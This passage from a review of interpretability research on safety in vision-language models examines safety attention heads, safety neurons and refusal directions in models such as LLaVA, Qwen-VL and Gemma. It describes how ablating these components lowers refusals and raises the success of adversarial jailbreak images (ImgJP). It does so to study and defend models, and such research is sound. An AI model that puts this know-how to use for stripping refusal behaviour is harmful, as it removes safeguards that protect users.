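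Zheng and colleagues also trained a classifier on the safety heads' outputs to sort requests into the 13 harmful scenarios and one harmless class. Trained on about 30% of the data, it was right 80% of the time in LLaVA, 74% in Qwen-VL-Chat and 64% in MiniGPT-4. The selected heads evidently carry much information about a request's topic. A head that helps the model refuse may need this information, but so may a head that helps it write a relevant answer.

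### Removing the heads that the probes select

To test whether the model uses these heads, the researchers disabled them by shrinking attention parameters almost to zero. Disabling the top 32 heads identified by the two-sample probes lowered the refusal rate by 15% and left the score on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, almost unchanged. Disabling 32 heads selected with probes trained on 10% of the data reduced general ability more.

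The text of the paper is inconsistent about the direction of some of these effects. It describes a 15% drop in refusals as heads are removed, and a few lines later a refusal rate that "steadily increases" as more of them go. The numbers from a second experiment support the drop. There the researchers used ImgJP, a set of images with barely visible noise optimised to make LLaVA-1.5-7B answer harmful requests:

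| Measure | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

The set contains only 60 such images, so the five-point changes with 16 and 32 heads removed could be noise. The jump with 64 heads removed is much larger, but some of it could come from broken output, because the researchers report that removing 64 heads severely impaired the model's general abilities on MM-SafetyBench.

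These results fit the earlier finding that silencing heads has a modest effect unless many are silenced at once. Silencing 32 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, or about 3%, had a noticeable effect, but the model apparently still refused most of the requests it had refused before.

The comparison with random heads is of limited use because removing 32 of them made the model give completely irrelevant responses, and a model that no longer answers the question is a poor baseline for refusal. Refusals are described as rising in this case, but in the next sentence removing probe-selected heads "also reduces" them, so the direction of the change is unclear. The responses may have become irrelevant because the random set happened to include a head that matters for nearly every task. If a model had 20 such heads among 1,024, a random set of 32 would include at least one about 47% of the time. A fairer control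 would average over many random sets and discard those that damage general ability.

The size of the 15% drop is also uncertain, because the paper gives two refusal rates for the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench. One passage reports 41.92%, but the attack success rate in the main evaluation implies 12.8%, which could not fall by 15 percentage points. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* found a refusal rate of only about 2% for the same model on the same benchmark. Differences in the keyword lists may explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues' list counts "It's important to note" and "It's essential to" as signs of refusal, so a full answer with a caveat could be counted as a refusal. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect fewer caveats rather than fewer refusals.

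### Detectors for three models

For each model, the researchers then joined the outputs of its safety heads into one vector and trained a logistic regression on it. If this detector flags a request, the defence adds an instruction to refuse and has the model respond again.

| Model | Lineage | Attack success on MM-SafetyBench | Harmless MM-SafetyBench requests answered | Attack success on VLGuard |
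|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama 2 | 87.2% → 3.6% | 94.9% → 90.0% | 83.9% → 2.6% |
| MiniGPT4-llama2-7B | Llama 2 | 77.7% → 4.8% | 93.4% → 91.6% | 46.4% → 1.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen | 91.9% → 3.5% | 97.1% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 1.2% |

The detectors work about equally well in all three models, and Qwen-VL-Chat does not lag behind as Qwen-VL did in the ablation study. This is the paper's best evidence for its claim of generality, because it shows that each model's heads contain information that distinguishes the harmful requests tested from the harmless ones. But the low attack success rates come from the added instruction, so they don't show that the selected heads produce refusals in the unmodified model. The text reports no ablation results for MiniGPT-4 or Qwen-VL-Chat, so among these three models there is causal evidence only for LLaVA.

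A detector can also do well on this dataset without selected heads. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* trained a linear probe on the models' output scores for the next token, using ten examples from the same collection of harmful and harmless pairs. The probe's accuracy was 97.0% in LLaVA-1.5, 98.6% in MiniGPT-v2 and 94.6% in Qwen-VL. The detector based on LLaVA's safety heads reached 95.4%.

Selecting heads does seem to help when the detector is applied to new data. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench classified 88.6% of VLGuard examples correctly, about ten percentage points less than one trained on VLGuard. Accuracy on VLGuard peaked at around 16 to 40 heads and then fell, although accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising. Detectors that used random heads transferred much worse.

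However, this transfer is between datasets within one model, and universality concerns transfer between models. The researchers selected heads and trained a detector separately for each VLM. A detector's weights would be of little use in an unrelated model, because separately trained networks don't order the entries of a head's output in the same way. LLaVA's head numbers could be reused in MiniGPT-4, since both models inherit them from Llama 2. A researcher could train a new detector in MiniGPT-4 on the head positions selected in LLaVA, then compare it with detectors trained on random positions and on the positions selected in MiniGPT-4 itself. Success would support the claim that safety heads occupy the same positions in these Llama 2 descendants, but it would not show whether the claim holds for Qwen-VL-Chat.

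### Counting safety heads in three versions of LLaVA

Zheng and colleagues propose that VLMs are easier to attack because adding vision reduces the number of safety heads. They compared three conditions: LLaVA-1.5-7B with a harmful text prompt and no image, the same model with images, and a version with additional safety training. The refusal rate was 24% lower with images than without them, and the safety training raised it from 41.92% to 81.28%. The number of heads with accurate probes also fell with images and rose after safety training.

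The text-only condition uses the same LLaVA weights as the image condition and changes only the input, so it does not test what happens when developers add vision to a language model. Every head has direct access to the harmful words when the request is plain text, but the model must first read them from a picture in the image version. More heads may pass the probe test without an image because the harmful content is easier to find. To test the proposed explanation, researchers would have to probe the original language model, Vicuna, before and after the training that turned it into LLaVA.

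The comparison with the safety-trained version is more informative, since training did change the weights. But the additional safety heads could be a result of the higher refusal rate rather than its cause. The probes read the last position before the response, where a model that is about to refuse may already represent that decision. If the model refuses 81% of harmful requests and few harmless ones, any head that reflects the coming refusal will separate the two groups, even if it contributes nothing to the refusal. Removing the heads that became accurate after safety training would help distinguish these explanations.

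The correlation is also weak evidence because it rests on only three cases. Even if the number of safety heads were unrelated to the refusal rate, ranking the three versions by each measure would give the same order one time in six. The three versions also share one architecture and lineage, so the correlation cannot show that models of other families refuse more when they have more safety heads.

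The experiment does show a problem with the share claim. In the same model, the number of heads above 80% depends on whether the request arrives as text or as an image, and it falls from over half of all heads to a small group as the probe's training data shrinks. The percentage of safety heads therefore depends on the dataset and probe as well as the model, so researchers can compare percentages between two VLMs only if they hold the dataset and probe constant.

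### What the probes may be learning from the data

Some of the probes' accuracy may come from the benchmark rather than from anything the language backbone does about safety. On MM-SafetyBench, classifiers that used only LLaVA's vision encoder reached 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy, nearly as much as the 95.4% from the backbone's heads. The encoder runs before the backbone and has no part in deciding whether to refuse, but the harmful and harmless examples differ only in their images, so it makes sense that its output can separate them. The backbone's heads could score highly by passing on a distinction already in their input, like the one Lee and colleagues found in the projector's output.

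On VLGuard, the same classifiers scored exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the backbone's activations are more robust across kinds of attack, but the score may reflect the dataset's design rather than a limit of the encoder. VLGuard pairs each harmless image with both a safe and an unsafe request. If an evaluation uses those pairs, a classifier that sees only the image must give both requests the same answer, so it will be right exactly half the time.

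In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined VLGuard and four other benchmarks for such shortcuts, which are rules that predict the label from the image or the text alone. They found that the request determines the label in VLGuard. A probe can therefore succeed on MM-SafetyBench using only the image and on VLGuard using only the text.

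Their own experiments show that a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts using text alone. They paired harmful and harmless prompts with identical photographs, so that the image could not reveal the label, and trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B. When they replaced every photograph with a plain grey image, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 for the real photographs. An AUROC of 0.9645 means that a random harmful example scored higher than a random harmless one about 96% of the time. Dropping every pair that contained a word from a list of 80 hazard terms made little difference, so the phrasing of the requests must also have revealed the label.

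Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in more detail for text-only requests in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out data from the same sources as the training data, but only 0% to 30.5% accurate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. On the original data, a much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the classifiers.

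The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the surrounding wording, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly labelled only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. They labelled 96% correctly after the requests were paraphrased to change the wording but keep the harmless meaning. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

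This matters for universality because the researchers found the same reliance on wording when they tested the altered requests on one model from each of the three families. They also found a sharp drop on unfamiliar data in all seven models. Similar probe results in LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat could likewise arise because the three models were tested on the same benchmark, even if they share no safety mechanism. Any capable VLM must carry the topic and phrasing of a request to the point where its answer begins, so some heads will probably separate two sets of requests that differ in topic or phrasing. Running the same probes on a model without safety training, or on two harmless topics, would show how much of the accuracy remains when safety is not involved.

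The transfer result is the strongest evidence against this objection. A detector that had learned only a visual style from MM-SafetyBench should score about 50% on VLGuard if VLGuard's evaluation pairs each image with both harmful and harmless requests. The actual detector scored 88.6%. The safety heads must therefore carry something that harmful phrases in images share with harmful requests in text. That could be a general representation of harm, but it could also be a set of alarming words and topics, since both benchmarks include overtly harmful content. Testing harmless requests that mention killing, weapons or hacking would help distinguish these explanations.

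Zhang and colleagues found much worse transfer between two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, where the danger depends more on the situation. Probes tested on the benchmark they weren't trained on had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67, close to chance, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark. Adjusting the threshold could not fix this, because the probes no longer reliably ranked hazards above harmless requests. The low accuracies in Wang and colleagues' study are more ambiguous, because a classifier with a badly placed threshold can miss nearly every example in a purely harmful dataset even if it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

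In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues combined a safe and a hazardous scene each with a request to act and a request for a description, giving groups of four cases. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe, so a rule based on the image or the text alone can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes on an intermediate layer ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. The hidden states of both models therefore contain the information needed to judge the image and request together.

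However, the researchers also processed the image and the request separately and gave both results to a probe, which succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. Most of the signal is therefore available without any interaction between image and text inside the model, and even success on this test would not identify a head that combines them. The study probes whole hidden states rather than single heads. Zhang and colleagues list Zheng and colleagues' safety heads among the methods with no reported results on such controls, but they did not run the controls on those heads, which might pass them.

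### Probing and ablation in the same model

Zheng and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by probing, and *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* ranked them by ablation, both using MM-SafetyBench. A direct comparison would show whether the two methods select the same heads, but both papers present their results as heatmaps and don't list head numbers, so this remains untested.

Ablation and probing are likely to agree only partly, because ablation changes a head's output at every position, while the probes read only the last one. An early head that moves information from the image to the middle of the question could strongly affect refusal but carry little signal at the last position. A head can also carry a clear signal that no later component uses. In addition, the ablation study ranked heads on 100 requests that the model had refused, whereas the probes were trained on harmful requests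 in general, most of which LLaVA answers.

If the lists were available, even a small overlap would be informative. In a model with 1,024 heads, random lists of 32 and ten heads would share 0.3 heads on average, and they would share three or more less than 1% of the time. Comparing the scores of all 1,024 heads would be better because it would show whether heads with accurate probes tend to have larger ablation effects, and the result wouldn't depend on either list's cutoff.

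A third method does give a head number for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *One Head to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that a single head can block over 98% of unsafe inputs, with a false-alarm rate below 5%, across several VLM architectures. The example commands in AIASLab's *Oh-Defense*, the code for that paper, use a head labelled [8,2], apparently head 2 in layer 8. Its relative depth is about 0.25, which fits the early concentration that the ablation study found in the same model. This match in depth is weak evidence, though, and the method could be detecting differences in the text alone, because the commands contrast VLSafe, which states harmful intent openly in the text and adds harmless images, with ordinary instructions from another source.

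AIASLab also lists Qwen2-VL-7B, Aya-Vision-8B and Phi-3.5-Vision as supported models, a wider range of families than in the other two studies. But the instructions give no head numbers for these three, and finding a best head in each model is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers could still compare the heads' relative depths, what they attend to, and how much more each contributes than the second-best head in its model.

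## Safety neurons in ten vision-language models

The ablation and probing experiments on heads cover only a few VLMs, nearly all with about 7 billion parameters and most derived from Llama 2. Li and colleagues ran the same test on ten newer VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters, six of them from the Qwen series. This appears to be the broadest comparison of safety components in VLMs so far, but it covers neurons rather than attention heads.

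### What counts as a neuron

The feed-forward block in each layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), has two parallel branches in most current models. From the residual-stream vector $x$ it computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the gate branch therefore controls how much of the matching entry in the other branch gets through.

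Li and colleagues define a neuron as any entry in either MLP branch or in the vectors that the MLP and the attention block write to the residual stream. This gives about a million neurons per model, which they measure at the last position of the prompt. They searched for text safety neurons in both MLP branches and the attention output. For images, they also searched the MLP output.

### From a million candidates to about ninety neurons

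The researchers labeled their data by giving each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless text requests and checking whether it refused. They kept only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered.

These labels give less protection than they seem to against probes that learn topics. Every request in the refused group is harmful and every request in the answered group is harmless, so a probe that detects only topics could separate the groups perfectly. The researchers discarded the cases that could distinguish refusal from topic, which are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Most of the evidence for that distinction therefore has to come from the causal test that follows.

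Before activation patching, linear probes reduce the number of neurons to test. A neuron remains a candidate if its activation differs between the two groups far more than is typical for its layer, which leaves 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model. Only the 500 highest-ranked candidates undergo patching.

The researchers replaced the activation of each of these neurons, one at a time, with its average over harmless requests. They then measured the total probability the model gives to the first tokens of 17 refusal phrases. If replacing neuron $n$'s activation lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.88, its effect $\Delta P_n$ is 0.02. Substituting an average is gentler than setting activations to zero or flattening a head's attention.

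Patching almost any neuron will shift the probability a little. To find out how much shift is ordinary, the researchers also patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions, and computed

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average effect over 250 harmful requests, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' effects.

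With 500 tests at the usual 5% level, about 25 neurons would pass even if none had anything to do with refusal. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the neurons that pass. If 76 of 500 pass, each must have a p-value below $0.05 \times 76/500 = 0.0076$, which means a $Z_n$ above about 2.4. These p-values assume that the controls' effects follow a bell curve. If a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects, more false positives will pass, and 300 controls are too few to reveal much about such rare cases.

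### Backups, counterweights and repeated detection

After confirming a set of neurons, Li and colleagues held them at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in all. They did this because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model and saw a later attention layer contribute more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation for single heads across several model families and sizes, though it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

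In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, and three heads help write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

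A search that runs only once can miss backup neurons. In the ten models Li and colleagues studied, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final set of safety neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

The neurons from later rounds need not be backups, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are active all along and push against the main component. In their account, the contribution of a unit $r$ changes linearly with the strength $\lambda$ of the main component's signal:

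$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 after the ablation, although the ablation hasn't switched anything on. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four language models. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A neuron like this would fail the first round of a search for safety neurons because patching it makes refusal more likely, but it could pass the second round.

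A neuron may also turn up in the second round simply because it just missed the cutoff in the first, for example by ranking 510th. Each round causally tests only 500 of roughly 2,000 candidates.

Measuring each neuron's effect before and after the earlier neurons are held fixed would help separate these explanations. Gong and colleagues rank heads by the difference between those two measurements, and their ranking identifies the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 0.941. The best ranking that used only the ablated model, as Li and colleagues' later rounds do, reached 0.767.

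Self-repair also makes heads harder to compare between models. Two VLMs could contain the same group of redundant heads but rely on different members of it, and a one-pass ablation would then produce a different list of heads for each.

### Text safety neurons in every model

The pipeline found text safety neurons in all ten VLMs. The table gives their number and the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, when the researchers held them all at their average values on harmless inputs. Do-Not-Answer is a benchmark that was not used in the search. GPT-4o judged which responses were refusals, except in the last column, which counts stock refusal phrases.

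| Model | Neurons (rounds 1 + 2 + 3) | Held-out requests | Do-Not-Answer | Do-Not-Answer, stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 (76 + 22 + 7) | −21.0 | −16.5 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 (34 + 10 + 4) | −33.0 | −21.0 | −22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 (55 + 26 + 11) | −15.5 | −7.5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 (50 + 10 + 13) | −14.5 | −4.5 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 (67 + 30 + 3) | −9.0 | −7.5 | −30.5 |
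| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 (50 + 55 + 25) | −9.0 | −7.5 | −35.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 (60 + 11 + 11) | −21.0 | −15.0 | −21.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 (43 + 21 + 13) | −18.5 | −11.5 | −22.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 (64 + 29 + 30) | −17.5 | −2.0 | −23.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 (40 + 1 + 10) | −29.5 | −8.0 | −17.0 |

The average is 88 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total. Broken output probably doesn't explain the lost refusals, because MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. These results are fairly good evidence for the presence claim at the level of neurons. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also patched random sets of the same size, since they only ran controls on neurons patched one at a time. The smallest effect, in Gemma-4-31B on Do-Not-Answer, was four responses out of 200.

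The 2B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL have 48, 92 and 73 text safety neurons, so the count does not consistently increase with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that how developers align a model matters more than its number of parameters.

These counts are a weak basis for comparing models, however. Each round tests 500 candidates whatever the model's size, which limits how far the count could grow in a larger model. The threshold for passing also depends on how much the control neurons in each model matter, whereas a comparison of shares would need a fixed effect size. Nor does a higher count mean that more of the refusal behaviour depends on these neurons. The two models with the fewest, Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V, lost the most refusals on the held-out requests.

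The effects do suggest that the smallest Qwen3-VL differs from the other two. On held-out requests, patching lowered refusals by 33 points in the 2B model and by about 15 in the 8B and 32B models. The larger models may spread refusal over more neurons, or have more backup neurons that three rounds didn't reach.

### Losing the refusal or only its wording

Some of these neurons seem to affect how a model phrases a refusal rather than whether it refuses. On Do-Not-Answer, the share of responses with a stock refusal phrase fell by an average of 25 points across the ten models, but the share that GPT-4o judged to be refusals fell by only 10 points. In Gemma-4-31B, the drops were 23.5 and 2 points, so when Gemma stopped using phrases like "I cannot", it usually still declined in some other way.

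Li and colleagues raise this caveat and find that it depends on both the requests and the model. On the text-only harmful requests in their benchmark, ViSafe-Eval, judged refusals in Gemma fell almost as much as stock phrases did. In the two Qwen3.5 models, judged refusals fell only about a tenth as much as stock phrases, so there the neurons mostly affect wording.

The selection rule probably contributes to this. It selects neurons that make the first token of a refusal phrase more likely, so a neuron that merely makes "Sorry" a more likely opening would qualify. Studies of attention heads have the same problem when they score refusals by the first token or by keywords.

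### Harm in the text and harm in the image

When a benchmark pairs a harmful image with a harmful question, a model could be refusing because of either one. Li and colleagues built two benchmarks to separate these causes. They searched for image safety neurons with ViSafe-Detect, which has 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. Every image comes with the same neutral question, which asks for the steps of the activity shown, so any harmful content is in the image.

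ViSafe-Eval starts from 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refuse as plain text. For each request, it uses three kinds of question: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and the neutral question about steps. Each question appears under eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph, a harmful image, and an image of the harmful request's text. This gives 24 combinations per request, or about 11,300 prompts per model.

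Every model refused most harmful questions, whatever the image. When the image was harmful and the question unrelated, refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 41.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because harm in an image evidently does affect the models' responses when it is relevant to the answer. With the neutral question, nine of the ten models refused more than half of the harmful images, and Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%. Answering the neutral question would mean explaining how to do the harmful thing in the picture, whereas an unrelated question is usually safe to answer whatever the picture shows.

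The pipeline confirmed few image safety neurons, between zero and nine per model and 40 in total. Some had large effects on images from the collection used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single neuron accounted for a 40-point drop in refusals on held-out ViSafe-Detect images, but patching it changed nothing on ViSafe-Eval. In seven of the eight models with image safety neurons, patching them changed refusals on ViSafe-Eval by less than four points.

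Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to surface features of the images. The BeaverTails-V dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, while the harmless ones came from other collections, so a neuron sensitive to a dataset's visual style could easily pass the probes. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates, whether the risk lay mainly in the image or in the text. But a comparison of languages doesn't show whether different VLMs have similar safety neurons.

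GLM-4.1V and Gemma-4-31B were the two models without any image safety neurons. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful ViSafe-Detect images, so there were few refusals to trace. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90%, so its refusals must depend on something that patching one neuron at a time does not reveal.

Patching the text safety neurons lowered refusals of harmful images paired with the neutral question by an average of 20 points, compared with 43 points for directly harmful questions. This suggests that at least some of the processing that leads a model to refuse a harmful image runs through neurons that the researchers found using text alone.

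### Five directions for text, fifty for images?

Li and colleagues also looked for directions in the residual stream along which harmful and harmless inputs differ most. They ranked these directions by how well they separate the two, and erased the top $k$ from the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

They report that about five directions are enough for text, while images need at least 50. They compared the result with erasing random directions in only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the change in that model's refusal rate, in percentage points. The net effect is this change minus the change from erasing random directions.

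| Directions erased | Text | Text, random | Text, net | Image | Image, random | Image, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The researchers point out that the net effect for images grows from −22 points with five directions to −28 with 50. But a single direction already produces a net effect of −25 points, nearly 90% of the effect with 50, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that image safety needs at least 50 directions.

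The text figures are weak for a different reason. The model refuses about 90% of the text requests in ViSafe-Eval, and erasing five directions lowers refusals by a net four points. Erasing further directions at that layer therefore adds little, but most of the refusal behaviour remains with or without them.

In the three Qwen3-VL models, the effect for images grew by 9 to 35 points when the number of directions rose from five to 50. These models had no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of that growth is related to safety. In Qwen2.5-VL, 14 of the 20 points of growth also appeared with random directions. A similar effect probably can't explain all 35 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, but it might explain the smaller increases. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the complexity of image safety from the complexity of images in general.

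### Whether attention or MLPs carry refusal

In the five models whose neuron positions Li and colleagues show, most text safety neurons are MLP gates in the middle layers. The search was poorly suited to finding attention heads, so this result does not establish that refusal depends mainly on MLPs and that safety heads play a minor part. Each entry of the attention output is a sum over all the heads in the layer, so patching one entry changes a small slice of every head's output and leaves the rest in place. If a head spreads its signal over thousands of entries, no single entry will matter much, even if removing the whole head would stop the model from refusing. An MLP gate controls a whole vector that the block writes to the residual stream, so testing one neuron at a time favours gates.

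Experiments with text-only prompts also provide evidence for MLPs. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, estimated which components matter for refusal in Llama and Gemma models, and state that the estimated importance is concentrated most strongly in MLP outputs. They give no figures for attention for comparison, and they restricted the rest of their search to MLP outputs.

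Their method also compares a harmful request followed by the start of a refusal with the same request followed by the start of an answer. It may therefore identify what keeps a refusal going once it has begun, rather than what makes the model refuse.

The depths don't match Li and colleagues' results either. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selected MLP outputs cluster in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, with few in the middle. To check the selection, Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse more, changing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked outputs. Changing the highest-ranked outputs gave refusal rates about 20 points higher on average in Llama, but only about four points higher in Gemma-3-4B-IT, so the ranking is much weaker evidence of where refusal is located in Gemma.

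Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave text prompts to four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters and searched each for a small set of attention blocks and MLPs that could reproduce most of the effect of erasing the refusal direction at a chosen layer. The four sets contain 13 attention blocks and 32 MLPs in total. They then measured how much each component in these sets added to the refusal direction. In all four models, the largest single contributions came from attention. The MLPs each contributed less and were spread over more layers, and two in Qwen3-4B subtracted from the direction.

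Both this study and Li and colleagues' gates are consistent with attention making a few large contributions and MLPs making many small ones. But Siu and colleagues tested whole attention blocks, so their results don't show how many heads are responsible.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ablated individual heads in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to study the signal that distinguishes "I don't know" refusals from safety refusals. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to that signal weakened it far more than removing random heads did. Some weakening was to be expected, since they chose the heads for their contribution to the signal. MLPs in the final layer also contributed to it.

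Attention heads and MLPs may do different jobs, with heads routing a signal that MLPs store or transform. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of refusal in reasoning models, calls attention heads "the main carriers of information routing". Some version of this must be true, because only heads move information between positions. If an MLP gate at the last position of the prompt responds to a harmful word in the middle of the request, some head must have moved that information there. Research on text-only models describes a similar division among heads, with some triggering a refusal signal and others amplifying it.

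This leaves open whether few or many heads carry the signal to the safety neurons, and whether those heads specialise in safety or carry the meaning of any request. The ten VLMs could share mid-layer safety gates but feed them through quite different heads. To find out, researchers could replace the output of one head at a time with its output on a matched harmless request, and measure how far the activations of the known text safety neurons fall. This measurement would not depend on first tokens or stock phrases, and the neurons have already been identified in all ten models.

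## Where a safety verdict forms in different vision-language models

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* traces how information about a hazard travels from the image and the request to the point where the answer begins, in eight VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers told each model to act as a safety classifier rather than respond to the request. The models had to answer "Yes" if the image and the request were safe together and "No" if they were unsafe.

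### Pairs that differ in one word or one small region

Their benchmark, SSU-Bench, consists of pairs in which each image and each request is harmless alone, but one of the two combinations is unsafe. In 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and the wording of the request changes. For example, a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge comes once with "Can I stand behind the railing?" and once with "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Another 60 pairs keep the request and edit a small part of the image, for instance by turning a traffic light red. Half of these edits affect less than 3% of the image.

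Because the two inputs otherwise match, the researchers could compare a model's internal states position by position, and differences in topic or phrasing can explain little of what they found. The control is imperfect because the changed word sometimes reveals the answer without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43 of the 57 text pairs correctly with the image and still got 23 right without it. Excluding the pairs that a model could judge without the image moved the main results by at most one layer.

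### Patching and the handoff layer

To find where the verdict is at each layer, the researchers ran the model on the unsafe input but replaced the residual stream at chosen positions with its values from the safe input. Let $P^s$ and $P^u$ be the probability of answering "safe" on the two inputs, and $\tilde{P}^u$ the probability on the unsafe input after patching. The normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}^{u} - P^{u}}{P^{s} - P^{u}}$$

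If the model gives 0.9 for the safe input and 0.1 for the unsafe one, a patch that raises the 0.1 to 0.7 has a recovery of 0.75.

The handoff layer is the first layer at which patching only the final token, where the model produces its answer, gives an average recovery above 0.5. The analysis uses only pairs that a model judged correctly, which leaves 24 to 37 text pairs and 15 to 28 image pairs for each of the three main models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

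The verdict went through the same stages in all three models. In early layers, the changed word or image region carries it. Patching the word restores the safe answer almost completely. Patching the edited image region gives an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, even though the region contains only about 4% to 6% of the image's tokens. Patching the same number of random image tokens gives at most 0.02. In middle layers, the text after the changed word or after the image carries the verdict, with peak recoveries between 0.52 and 0.94. From the handoff layer on, the final token carries it. Patching that token gives an average recovery of at most 0.03 before the handoff layer and at least 0.91 from that layer on.

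The early and late stages had to appear in some form. The changed word is the only difference between the two runs at the input, and the model's answer comes from the final token, so patching that token after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1. The informative findings are that the verdict passes through the text in between and arrives at the final token abruptly.

Attention knockout confirms that the final token gets nearly all its information about the hazard from the text after the image, rather than directly from the image. This method blocks one set of positions from attending to another in a few consecutive layers, then measures how much of the gap between the model's answers to the safe and unsafe inputs remains. For image pairs, blocking the final token from attending to the image left at least 92% of the gap, even when the block covered every layer. Blocking the text after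 the image from attending to the image left only 24% to 56% of the gap in the most sensitive layers.

### The handoff in eight models

| Model | Layers | Handoff layer (text / image pairs) | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 26 / 26 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 / 20 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 / 44 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 / 18 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
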